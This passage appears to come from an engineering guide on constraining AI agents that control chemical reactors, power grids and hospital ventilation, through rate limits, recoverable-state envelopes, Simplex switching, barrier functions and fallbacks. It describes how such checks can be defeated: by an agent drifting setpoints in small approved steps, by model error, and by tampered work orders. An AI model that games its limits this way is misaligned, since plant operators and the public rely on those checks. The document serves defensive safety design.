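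Their language model adjusted a conventional controller that drove the motors. Before the new tuning could take effect, it had to pass three tests in simulation:

- The motors' torque, and how fast the torque changed, had to stay within limits.
- The controller had to perform better than the current one on a combined measure of accuracy, overshoot and settling time.
- The error had to stay within a set tolerance even if the simulated machine's properties were somewhat wrong.

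The table shows the typical error in tension (root mean square, in newtons) for two tasks. The comparison controller used model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the machine.

| Controller | Changing the tension | Changing the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tuning | 2.36 | 1.67 |
| After the first adjustment | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| After the second | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| After the third | Not needed | 0.29 |
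| Model predictive control | 1.62 | 1.01 |

The errors fell by 56% and 82%, but the "real" machine was itself a simulation. The improvement is still useful because Li and colleagues deliberately made the checking model inaccurate, for example by giving it a third less friction. They do not report how many proposals the check rejected, so the study is better evidence that a language model can tune a controller than that the check prevents dangerous tuning.

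The test for rapid torque changes also applies only before the controller starts. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the torque could change faster than it did in simulation, so the motors still need their own limits. The requirement for better performance would reject a safer tuning that made the machine slightly less accurate.

### Small steps that add up

Even if each change an agent makes passes every check, the changes can add up to put the plant in a dangerous state. For example, a limit of 0.1 K every five minutes still allows a temperature setting to drift by almost 29 K in a day.

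Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, observed such a drift in a simulated distillation column, where a language model set new purity targets every five minutes and a rate limiter slowed the changes. Under one set of conditions, the model stopped targeting the specification in six of ten runs and repeatedly reset its target to match the column's drifting state.

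Rosenthal then added a check that simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked any target that would break one of nine limits. The early steps of the drift passed because each new target would have been safe if the model had held it there. When the check finally blocked a step, it returned to the last accepted target, which had already drifted. It also blocked the model's late attempt to go back to the specification, because the sudden change would have required an impossible negative flow.

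In those conditions, the check cut the accumulated error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77. One extra line in the model's instructions stopped the drift in all ten runs, which is encouraging, but the test covered one model on one simulated column.

A cumulative budget addresses this problem if it measures the setting's distance from a value that people have approved. If it measured from the last accepted value, the reference would drift with the agent. The budget should also allow moves back towards the approved value. If it counts every movement in either direction, an agent that has gone 3 °C too far may have no budget left to return.

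The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of limiting the size of each command but not the total movement. Its MCAS software, which used no AI, automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. In two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor reading activated it repeatedly. The US aviation regulator found that each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position (FAA, 2020). When pilots corrected the movement and released the trim switch, the system reset and moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

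Each command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, according to official findings on the first crash reproduced by AirInsight. Repeated commands could move it to its maximum, which pilots could not counter using only the elevator, their main pitch control. Boeing had not evaluated this combined effect. The redesigned system can activate only once per event and must stop while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

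Resetting an agent's budget needs similar care. Correcting one of the agent's mistakes should not automatically give it a fresh allowance to repeat the mistake. An hourly budget also resets without anyone deciding that more movement is safe, so it needs a total limit too.

Hard limits also need some room around the normal setting. In a larger set of Rosenthal's simulations, 534 of the check's 590 interventions occurred because the normal specification was exactly on a safety limit. In one set of conditions, all 50 runs stopped at the first step. Under the sizing rule, a margin of zero allows a maximum rate of zero, so the engineers have to change the specification or justify a different limit before an agent can do anything useful.

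### Many units moving together

The sizing rule applies to the combined effect of everything the agent controls. If three settings can each warm the tank by 0.4 K per minute, together they use up its 6 K of margin in five minutes. The designer has to divide the 0.4 K per minute among them, or have the control system add up their effects and limit the total.

Limiting speed is harder across many sites. Suppose each 10 MW battery in the earlier fleet of 500, all running the same agent, is allowed to change its output by 1 MW per second. Each battery would take ten seconds to reach full power, which may seem gentle to its owner, but together they would add 500 MW every second. On Great Britain's 2019 grid, that would raise the frequency by 0.5 Hz in about four seconds if nothing else responded. Ramp limits would have softened the abrupt changes from some generators before the Iberian blackout,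 but limits on each unit do not control how many units move at once.

If the grid can tolerate a change of only 50 MW per second from a fleet of 500 batteries, an equal share is 0.1 MW per second for each battery. This limit is safe, but it leaves most of the allowance unused when only a few batteries need to change their output. A central controller could let 50 of them change at 1 MW per second while the other 450 hold steady. If the controller loses contact with the batteries, all of them have to stop changing their output before any can safely return to its equal share. Otherwise, a battery that missed the message could keep using the faster rate while the others started changing too, and the total could exceed 50 MW per second.

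## Keeping the plant in states it can be brought back from

A rate limiter gives people time to reverse a wrong command, but reversing the command does not always reverse its result. An operator can close a feed valve within seconds, but the chemical that has already passed through it stays in the reactor.

| Command | Time to reverse the command | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a reactor's feed valve | Seconds | Unreacted chemical in the vessel |
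| Slowing an isolation room's exhaust fan until the airflow reverses | Seconds | Germs in the corridor, for two hours or more |
| Tripping an oil refinery | Seconds | Weeks of reduced production, as in Great Britain in 2019 |

Some actions cannot be reversed. *LabGuard* (2026) describes software that turns written laboratory rules into automatic checks on an AI agent's actions. In one example, the software blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, so a check after the transfer would be too late to prevent the release.

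### Safe states and recoverable states

A plant is in a safe state if it is within its safety limits now, even if it is already certain to leave them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and no brakes can prevent that.

A recoverable state is one from which a trusted backup can still keep the plant within its safety limits. The backup might be a simple controller or a valve that closes. The reversible-action envelope is the set of actions that, if taken now, would leave the plant in a recoverable state.

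Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour needs 125 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and 250 metres if its brakes are worn and only half as strong. At that speed, a car 200 metres from a wall is in a recoverable state with good brakes but not with worn ones.

### A fed-batch reactor

In a fed-batch reactor, one chemical is in the vessel from the start and operators add the other gradually. If the added chemical reacts about as fast as it arrives, little of it is left unreacted at any time, and closing the feed valve soon stops the heat. If it builds up, the unreacted chemical can keep releasing heat after the valve is closed, and operators have no way to shut that heat off.

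Take an invented reactor at 80 °C. If the full charge of the added chemical reacted at once without cooling, the mixture would warm by 150 K. Laboratory tests show that at 125 °C the mixture would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate of decomposition, so the designer makes 125 °C the ceiling. With a fraction a of the full charge unreacted, the highest temperature the mixture can reach after a total loss of cooling is

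highest temperature = 80 + 150 · a

This stays at or below 125 °C if a is no more than 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30. As long as the mixture contains no more than 30% of the full charge in unreacted form, stopping the feed is always enough, even if the cooling fails at the same moment. At 40%, the mixture could reach 140 °C with the feed valve already closed.

The 30% figure assumes that the feed adds little to the total mass. If the vessel holds only 60% of its final mass when feeding starts, the same amount of unreacted chemical heats less material, so the limit at that point is 18%.

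Suppose the agent adds 20% of the charge per hour and the reaction has a time constant τ of one hour. The unreacted fraction then changes at the rate

da/dt = feed rate − a/τ

and levels off at 20%. If the agent then wrongly opens the valve to 60% per hour, the fraction reaches 30% after 17 minutes. Until then, closing the valve puts everything right.

The envelope shrinks as unreacted chemical builds up. At 20% unreacted, the agent can add a sudden dose of up to 10% of the charge, but at 28% it can add only 2%. A fixed limit of 5% per dose would allow a 5% dose in both states, although the plant could recover from it only in the first.

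Cooling the reactor as a precaution can also leave it in a state it can't be brought back from. At 70 °C the limit on the unreacted fraction rises to 37%, because the mixture has further to warm. But with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, the reaction's time constant rises to 2.7 hours, and at the same feed rate the unreacted fraction climbs toward 54%. If the agent lowers the setpoint two hours into the feed, the fraction passes the limit about two hours later, without any further command. To cool the reactor safely, the agent would also have to cut the feed to less than about 14% per hour.

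### Envelopes for a grid and a hospital room

A grid's state can stop being recoverable while its frequency stays at exactly 50 Hz. Suppose an agent uses a group of batteries to trade electricity. If a power station fails, the batteries must also deliver 100 MW for 15 minutes, until slower reserves take over, which requires 25 MWh of stored energy. If the agent has sold all but 20 MWh when a station fails, the batteries will run out three minutes too early. The agent could recharge them in three minutes, but a station might fail before it did. The envelope should therefore allow the agent to trade only the energy above 25 MWh.

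In the hypothetical isolation room, the backup returns both fans to fixed speeds. Suppose this takes five seconds, during which the pressure difference can shrink by another 0.3 Pa per second, or 1.5 Pa in total. To keep the difference from falling below the 2.5 Pa minimum, the backup has to start while it is at least 4 Pa. At 3 Pa the room still meets the minimum but is no longer in a recoverable state.

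### Switching to a trusted controller

Engineers have three main ways to enforce an envelope automatically. The oldest is the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted controller takes over when the plant reaches the edge of its recoverable states. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to let factories replace control software without stopping production. They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it. Audience members could put any bug they liked into the new control program, and the rod still stayed up. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*, applied Simplex to a process that deposits thin films from a gas.

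The edge is often an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the recoverable states as those for which

xᵀPx < 1

Here x lists how far each measurement is from its target, and P is a matrix that engineers calculate for the trusted controller. For a vessel with two measurements, the condition might be

(temperature error ÷ 10 K)² + (pressure error ÷ 1 bar)² < 1

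With errors of 6 K and 0.6 bar, the sum is 0.72, so the trusted controller can still recover. With errors of 8 K and 0.8 bar, the sum is 1.28, and the controller may not be able to recover. It could handle either error alone, so separate limits on temperature and pressure would miss this case.

The switch has to happen slightly inside the edge of the region, because the plant keeps moving between checks. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common method is to shrink the region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If a temperature can change by 0.2 K per second and the software checks it every five seconds, the switch should happen at least 1 K before the edge.

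An emergency system on the F-16 fighter applies the same idea to a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and ordered the student three times to pull up, but had no way to control the student's aircraft. At about the third call, the system automatically levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

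Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested the method with a learned controller. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to control the voltage of solar panels on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid. A conventional controller served as the backup. The software used a function h that is positive only where the backup can recover, and it switched when

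predicted h one step ahead − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

or when the plant came within one step of its operating limits.

Damare and colleagues tested whether the software switched to the backup too early by running a controller that kept raising the voltage. The safety limit was 0.4944 kilovolts (kV), and the software switched at 0.4921 kV on average. That was about three steps of 3.2 milliseconds each, or about nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. In separate runs comparing the trained network's performance with the backup's, the network never triggered the switch.

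Control should return to the agent only once the plant is some way inside the edge, because the two controllers may keep alternating if it returns sooner. Damare and colleagues return it only when h would last several more steps at its present rate of change.

Simplex is attractive for AI agents mainly because its proof concerns the backup and the switch and does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the proof when the main controller changes. A retrained agent still needs new tests, because it may reach the edge of the recoverable states more often.

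Relying on a backup controller restricts the agent to states the backup can handle. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha describes this arrangement on the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller is based on the older and simpler control laws of the 747. The advanced controller should keep the aircraft in states where the simpler one could still fly it.

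### Correcting the action

Simplex replaces the agent's control completely. A control barrier function instead corrects an action just enough to keep the plant safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, measure the safety margin with a function h that is zero at the limit and positive inside it. Every action has to satisfy

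dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) is zero at the limit and grows with the margin. In the simplest version, α(h) = γh, so the margin can shrink by at most a fixed proportion per hour. It can approach zero but never pass it.

For the reactor at 80 °C, the margin is h = 0.30 − a. Substituting the equation for a gives a limit on the feed:

feed rate ≤ a/τ + γ · (0.30 − a)

With τ at one hour and γ at 2 per hour, the limits are:

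| Unreacted fraction of the charge | Highest feed rate allowed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% per hour |
| 10% | 50% per hour |
| 20% | 40% per hour |
| 28% | 32% per hour |
| 30% | 30% per hour |

If the agent asks for 20% per hour, the filter changes nothing. If it asks for 60% when the unreacted fraction is 20%, the filter allows 40%. At the limit, the reaction uses up 30% of the charge per hour and the feed replaces exactly that much.

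Earlier methods required that the margin never shrink, which Ames and colleagues considered too restrictive. On this reactor, that rule would forbid adding any feed to a vessel that held no unreacted material, so the batch could never start.

If the agent controls one valve, the filter caps the command. If the agent controls several, the filter looks for the set of commands closest to the agent's that satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues write this search as a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem. They tested the method in simulation on a car's cruise control and lane keeping.

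The method works only if at least one available command always satisfies the condition. In the reactor, closing the feed valve does, because it never increases the unreacted fraction. No command does for the car two feet from the wall, so a designer has to choose a margin that accounts for stopping distance as well as present distance.

### Releasing an action only with a backup plan

Some plants have no convenient formula for the edge of their recoverable states. A predictive filter avoids the need for one by searching for a backup plan each time the agent proposes an action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, express the search as

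minimise |u₀ − u_agent|

where u_agent is the agent's proposed action and u₀ is the first action of a plan. The whole plan must keep the simulated plant within its limits, use only commands the equipment can carry out, and end in a state where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. If such a plan can begin with the agent's action, the filter releases it unchanged. Otherwise it uses the closest action for which a plan exists.

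Suppose 24% of the charge is unreacted and the agent proposes adding another 10%. The backup plan is to close the valve and let the mixture finish reacting, and the designer assumes that the cooling fails. The simulated temperature peaks at 131 °C, so the filter reduces the dose to 6%, which lowers the peak to 125 °C.

If a disturbance prevents the filter from finding a new plan at the next step, the filter follows the rest of the previous one. By the end of that plan, the plant is back in a state where the known controller can take over.

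The requirement about the final state matters most for slow hazards. The runaway at Seveso took seven hours to develop, so a check that simulated only the next 30 minutes would probably have found nothing wrong with pausing the batch. A predictive filter that looked ahead the same 30 minutes would have rejected the pause unless the plan ended in a state where the batch was known to be safe to leave.

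| Method | What happens to a dangerous action | What engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The trusted controller takes over | The edge of the backup's recoverable states |
| Control barrier function | The filter corrects it as little as possible | A formula for the safety margin and how each command changes it |
| Predictive filter | The filter uses the closest action that has a backup plan | A model fast enough to search between actions |

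*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) favours Simplex where computing power is limited. It also warns that filters can chatter, switching their corrections rapidly back and forth, which would wear out a valve. For a fed-batch reactor with one feed valve, a barrier function is probably the easiest choice because its formula is short enough to check by hand.

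### Checking an agent's grid commands

A language-model agent on a power grid can write a correctly formed command that would be dangerous to carry out, such as one that follows a tampered work order and disconnects a heavily loaded line. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a program that simulates each command before releasing it. The agent has no direct access to the equipment and can propose only four kinds of command: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some demand, or doing nothing.

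The release rule is

release = (the command is well formed) × (the simulated result is within limits)

where each term is 1 if true and 0 if false. The simulated grid must stay in one piece, with every line and generator within its rating and no more customers disconnected than the rules allow. If the command fails, the program does nothing to the grid, lists the limits the command would have broken, and refers the matter to a person or a separately certified controller.

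Rafy tested this on a standard model grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines or transformers. A random program, not a language model, made the proposals. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% in each of 500 simulated attacks, and it did so 421 times. Because Rafy chose that probability, the result doesn't measure how often a real agent would propose an unsafe command.

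Checking only that commands were well formed let all 421 through, and a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through, and its check took less than 0.44 milliseconds in 95% of cases. It blocked none of the safe commands in the ordinary trials.

Rafy used the same grid model to label commands as unsafe and to check them, so the zero shows only that the program applies its own rules correctly. The more useful experiment made the real grid differ from the model, and the table gives the share of truly unsafe commands that the program then accepted.

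| Size of the error | Each load wrong by up to this much, in either direction | Every line's real rating lower than the model's by this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

By the measure used for alarms, the check reduces the risk from unsafe proposals by a factor of about 18 with 20% load errors, but only about three with 20% rating errors. This is because load errors partly cancel out, while ratings that are all too high make every line look stronger than it is. If engineers suspect real ratings could be 20% lower, they can enter 80% of the nominal values, though the program will then also reject some safe commands.

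The simulation also leaves out voltage, reactive power and the chain reactions that follow a trip, so it would not have flagged the abrupt changes in solar output that preceded the Iberian blackout. Rafy's rule tests whether the next state is safe, which is a weaker test than whether it is recoverable. Opening one line might leave every other line within its rating, but losing another to lightning could then overload the rest. To enforce an envelope of recoverable states, the program would have to simulate that next failure too.

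### Language models that recover from faults

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used the same kind of check for a harder task, in which language-model agents had to work out how to keep a plant running after part of it failed. One agent chose a target state, and another chose the commands or setpoints to reach it. Conventional software then simulated the proposal and checked it against the plant's interlocks and limits. If the proposal failed, the agents received the reasons and tried again. If they found no acceptable answer in time, a safety fallback took control.

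Both test plants, a set of mixing tanks and a continuously fed reactor with a cooling jacket, were simulations. Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models. The totals for the mixing tanks appear to include ten runs without a fault.

| Plant | Model | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | GPT-4.1-mini | 60 of 60 | 32.7 seconds |
| Mixing tanks | GPT-4o-mini | 51 of 60 | 40.7 seconds |
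| Reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | 28 of 30 | 51.9 seconds |
| Reactor | GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 30 | 43.3 seconds |

For the reactor, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the agents used up their retries and the fallback took over, even if the plant kept operating.

The most relevant fault left the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable answer in all ten runs. It took 54 seconds on average and usually needed about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs, and in the other six it kept proposing setpoints that failed the simulation until it ran out of attempts. More time probably would not have helped it much.

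On the mixing tanks, GPT-4o-mini never left out equipment it needed, but when a pump was failing, it often switched on that pump unnecessarily. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to the equipment that its chosen plan allows. When a sensor was faulty, the model sent liquid through a bypass although the normal route still worked.

An average of 54 seconds is far too long when grid frequency is falling. It would fit within the two minutes available in the earlier reactor example at 405 K (132 °C), but a designer has to plan for the longest time, not the average. A faster model would save only a few seconds per attempt, because each call to the model took about two or three seconds and most of the remaining time was spent retrieving data, running simulations and checking.

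The agents can keep working on a problem for as long as the plant stays in a recoverable state. When the measurements reach the limit of the recoverable range, the fallback has to take over, even if the agents are close to an answer. A poor or slow answer then reduces production rather than safety, provided that the fallback works for the fault in question.

### When the model of the plant is wrong

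All these methods rely on a model of the plant, either during operation or beforehand, when engineers work out the boundary of the recoverable states. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real plant differs significantly from the model.

Suppose the reaction in the fed-batch reactor is 20% slower than the model predicts. The barrier function then allows too much feed, and the unreacted fraction can settle at 33% instead of 30%. If cooling then fails, the mixture could reach 130 °C. If the designer sets the limit in the formula to 27%, the real fraction stays at or below 30% despite the model's error.

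Predictive filters need a margin that grows the further ahead they predict, because errors accumulate. If a temperature prediction could drift by 1 K every ten minutes, the filter should treat the 125 °C ceiling as 124 °C ten minutes ahead and 122 °C half an hour ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger build a similar margin into their method and show how its size relates to the probability of staying safe.

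An equipment fault can change the plant so much that a modest margin is not enough. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that Simplex was designed for software failures and may not work when a physical failure changes how the plant behaves. If dirt builds up in a cooling jacket, for example, the backup may no longer be able to recover from a state that engineers earlier proved safe. The fed-batch limit avoids this problem because it assumes no cooling at all. It still depends on the feed valve closing, so the plant needs a separate shut-off valve.

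Engineers can also build a filter from logs of an agent's past actions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses such logs to limit the probability that a language-model agent causes irreversible harm during a task of limited length. This method is useful for software tasks that no equations describe. But in a chemical plant, logs of normal operation may contain no sign of the worst hazard, as at T2 Laboratories.

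### Sensor faults and delay

Like an interlock, a filter can fail together with the agent if both use the same corrupted data, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns.

The unreacted fraction in the reactor has to be estimated, because no gauge measures it directly. One way is to calculate how much has reacted from the heat the jacket has removed, then subtract that from the amount added. Suppose 80% of the charge has been added and 52% has reacted, leaving 28% unreacted. If the flow meter reads 10% low, it shows only 72% added, and the estimate is 20%. The agent and the filter would both calculate that there was room for another 10%, when there was room for only 2%.

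The error grows with the amount added, so the estimate is worst late in the batch. With 90% added, the designer would have to stop at an estimated 21% to be sure of staying below 30%. Weighing the feed tank gives an independent figure. If that figure is accurate to 1%, the limit on the estimate can rise to about 29%. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that, in earlier research, better estimates of the plant's state allow less cautious filtering.

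Delay also uses up margin. In *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, Tabatabaeipour and Blanke treat the total time to detect, locate and recover from a fault as critical to safety. In the microgrid test, a signal took 4.34 milliseconds to reach the neural network and return, longer than one 3.2-millisecond step, so every action arrived a step late. Most of that delay came from the network connection. The switch came only about three steps before the violation, so a connection a few milliseconds slower could have been a serious problem if the backup had also depended on it.

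A higher γ makes the barrier function less sensitive to model error but more sensitive to delay. With the 20% slower reaction, raising γ from 2 to 10 per hour would make the unreacted fraction settle at 30.6% instead of 33%. But the feed could then stay high until the fraction was much closer to the limit. If the measurements were six minutes old and the agent asked for 60% per hour, the fraction would peak at about 31.3%, even with a perfect model. With γ at 2, the same delay would cause no overshoot.

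### Too much caution

Adding a margin for every possible error can make the envelope too small to be useful. In the fed-batch reactor, once the unreacted fraction reaches its limit, the feed rate cannot exceed the reaction rate. With a limit of 30%, adding the whole charge at that rate takes 3 hours 20 minutes. Lowering the limit to 27% adds 22 minutes, but lowering it to 15% doubles the time. If the filter delays a batch for hours and operators see no obvious reason, they may ask for a bypass.

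Measuring how early a filter intervenes is therefore useful. In the microgrid test, the switch came at a voltage only 0.46% below the limit, so little useful range was lost. Such a thin margin was reasonable because the model's voltage differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08% in that configuration. A real plant with less accurate models needs a wider margin.

Caution can also be dangerous when the plant is already outside its limits. Suppose a storm has overloaded three lines and an agent proposes a change that would relieve two of them. TwinGridShield would block the change because one line would still be overloaded, leaving all three overloaded until someone responded. Rafy's tests of model error excluded cases where the grid was already unsafe, so they do not show how often this might happen.

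Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) found in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even a small deviation from the model can leave a predictive filter without a valid plan. Their version allows the plan to break a limit at a penalty, so it can always find one, and it steers the plant back towards the states where the ordinary filter works. A simpler check can use the same principle by accepting an action that reduces every violation and creates no new one. On the overloaded grid, that rule would allow the agent's change as long as it did not add to the load on the third line.

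## Choosing what takes over when the agent fails or is cut off

When an AI agent crashes, loses its network connection or proposes a command that a filter rejects, something else has to control the plant. The simplest fallback is to switch the plant off, but some plants are dangerous when off.

### Plants that can stop and plants that cannot

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by stopping in a safe condition, and fail-operational if it keeps working. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reserves "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full performance, and calls a system "fail-degraded" if it continues with less. Some engineers use "fail-operational" for both, so a buyer should ask how much performance remains after a fault.

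One example is a car with two electric steering motors. If one motor fails, it stops applying force, which is a fail-safe response. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor is strong enough to steer the car alone. An agent can stop in the same way, as long as another controller keeps the plant running or shuts it down safely.

| Plant | What happens when it is off | What the plant needs |
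|---|---|---|
| Fed-batch reactor | Usually little, if not much unreacted chemical remains | A fail-safe stop |
| Power grid | Customers lose power, often for hours | Fail-operational control, if necessary at reduced performance |
| Isolation room | Germs can drift into the corridor | Fail-operational airflow |

A power grid has no safe off state. After the Iberian blackout of April 2025, operators had to rebuild the supply from power stations that can start without outside electricity. Some of the first attempts failed, and restoring Spain's transmission system took until 04:00 the next day, more than 15 hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates about 160 deaths beyond the seven that officials confirmed in Spain. Delays in emergency care may explain some of them, but the study could not establish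 individual causes.

The fallback for a grid agent must keep the power on for as many customers as possible. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes rotating outages that spare clinics and elevators, and a return to conventional scheduling that keeps the grid running if any one component fails.

Hospital ventilation also has to keep running. CDC's *Summary of Recommendations* (2003) advises hospitals not to shut it down in patient-care areas except for maintenance, repair, tests of backup equipment or new construction. It calls for emergency power and backup air handling for isolation rooms and operating theatres. HFM Magazine's *Planning and maintaining hospital air isolation rooms* recommends a spare fan where one exhaust system serves several isolation rooms.

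Separate equipment can make a large failure fairly harmless. *Challenging cases in infection prevention and control* (Seidelman, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that had to turn off one of its two central air handlers for about eight hours during a COVID-19 surge. The 15 negative-pressure rooms on that side kept working because they had their own exhaust fans. Those fans also seem to have drawn air from the ventilated half of the building, and carbon dioxide at the nursing stations rose only slightly. An operating theatre would have fared worse because it depends on supply air.

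### When a reactor's safe stop fails

A reactor can often stop safely, but the order of the steps matters. The fallback controller should close the feed before it applies full cooling, because cooling a reactor that is still receiving feed lets unreacted chemical build up. If the temperature keeps rising, the plant may be able to quench the mixture with cold liquid or add a chemical that stops the reaction. Some equipment stays dangerous after a shutdown. HSE warns that the insulation on a powder dryer can hold in heat long enough for leftover powder to start decomposing after the dryer is off.

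On 12 November 2024, a reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two people. No AI was involved. The times come from the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:39 pm | The vent valve closes without a command |
| 2:40 pm | The controller commands the valve to open fully, but it stays closed, and steam continues to heat the reactor |
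| 2:47 pm | The temperature passes its setpoint of 149 °C, and the controller shuts off the steam and starts the cooling water |
| 2:53 pm | A technician tries to open the valve with a wrench |
| 2:54 pm | The emergency relief opens, and the pressure falls briefly before rising fast |
| 2:57 pm | The reactor bursts at more than three times its maximum allowed pressure |

The vent valve was a "fail-open" type, designed to open if it loses its air or power supply, but that does not help if the valve is stuck. Stolte and colleagues point out that a system is fail-safe only for a particular combination of faults, so a supplier who calls a valve or an agent fail-safe should list the faults the claim covers.

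The cooling and relief systems worked but were too small, because the plant's managers did not know that the sugar could react so violently. The relief system would have needed to be four times larger. An automatic stop that cut the steam as soon as the valve failed to open would have acted seven minutes earlier. Even that might have been too late, since the strongest reaction in the CSB's laboratory tests began at 117 °C. The plant also had no record of the valve's actual position. Without that measurement, a fallback controller cannot detect that its command has had no effect and switch to another action.

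### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | Where it suits | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | A steady plant and a short silence | The plant is changing, or the last command was wrong |
| Return to a stored setpoint | A plant whose needs hardly vary | The plant's state no longer matches the setpoint |
| Hand over to a conventional controller | A plant that needs constant correction | The plant is already beyond what the controller can recover from |
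| Hand over to a person | A slow plant with a practised operator | The person has too little time, skill or information |

If the designer doesn't specify a fallback, the system often holds the last value. In the fed-batch reactor from the earlier sections, holding the normal feed of 20% of the charge per hour would be harmless until the whole charge was in. If the agent had just opened the valve to 60%, holding that value would use up the reactor's safety margin in 17 minutes. A similar problem arises when a grid battery is discharging to stop a fall in frequency. If the battery holds that output after the frequency recovers, it pushes the frequency too high. A held value should therefore expire after a set time and give way to another fallback.

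Refusing an agent's commands also means holding the last value, because the plant keeps running on its previous settings. *OperAItor* (2026) compares ways of checking an agent that responds to faults in a chemical plant. Three of the checks send no new commands if the agent's attempts fail. Another, which simulates the plant, can still apply a partial remedy if it works better than doing nothing in the simulation. This fallback is better when the plant is already getting worse, though the paper does not present any of its checks as a guarantee of safety.

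A stored setpoint works well for an isolation room, where the fallback can return the fans to fixed speeds. Staff still need to check those speeds periodically, because a clogged filter reduces airflow at the same fan speed. Even a cooler setpoint than usual would be dangerous on the fed-batch reactor while the feed was still open. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) describes a supervisor for energy systems that replaces an agent's unsafe action with either simple rules or operator-chosen setpoints. Rules are safer than a single stored setpoint when conditions vary, because they can take the current state into account.

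Conventional controllers are usually the best fallback for a plant that needs constant correction, and the government guidance also favours being able to return to them. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), software checks whether a learned controller's action would overload a line or let the frequency fall far enough to disconnect customers. If it would, the grid's ordinary PID-based control takes over. According to the paper, this keeps performance from falling below the present industry standard. That is true only if the PID-based control can cope with the state the learned controller left the grid in.

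The fallback may also need more control over the equipment than the agent had. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) requires this, because a fallback with only the same authority cannot undo what the learned controller did. This is clearest in an unstable plant, which drifts further from its target by itself, so the fallback has to overcome the drift as well as the agent's mistake. A rate limiter that restricts the agent should therefore not also slow the fallback's moves towards safety.

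Some equipment, such as the distillation column at Yokkaichi, has no conventional controller that can do the agent's job, so the owner has to choose between a safe stop and manual control.

### Avoiding a jump at the transfer

A standby controller that has been idle may start with an output very different from the agent's. Suppose the agent is holding a cooling valve 62% open. The standby PID controller's proportional and derivative terms total 5%, and its integral term, which depends on past errors, is at an outdated 30%. Its output is 35%, so the valve would close by 27 percentage points when the standby took over.

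The usual remedy is to calculate the integral term backwards from the present output:

integral term = present output − proportional term − derivative term

Here that gives 62 − 5 = 57%. The valve stays at 62%, and the controller adjusts it from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that does the calculation automatically. In MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer*, the standby controller continuously tracks the active controller's output, so it can take over at any moment.

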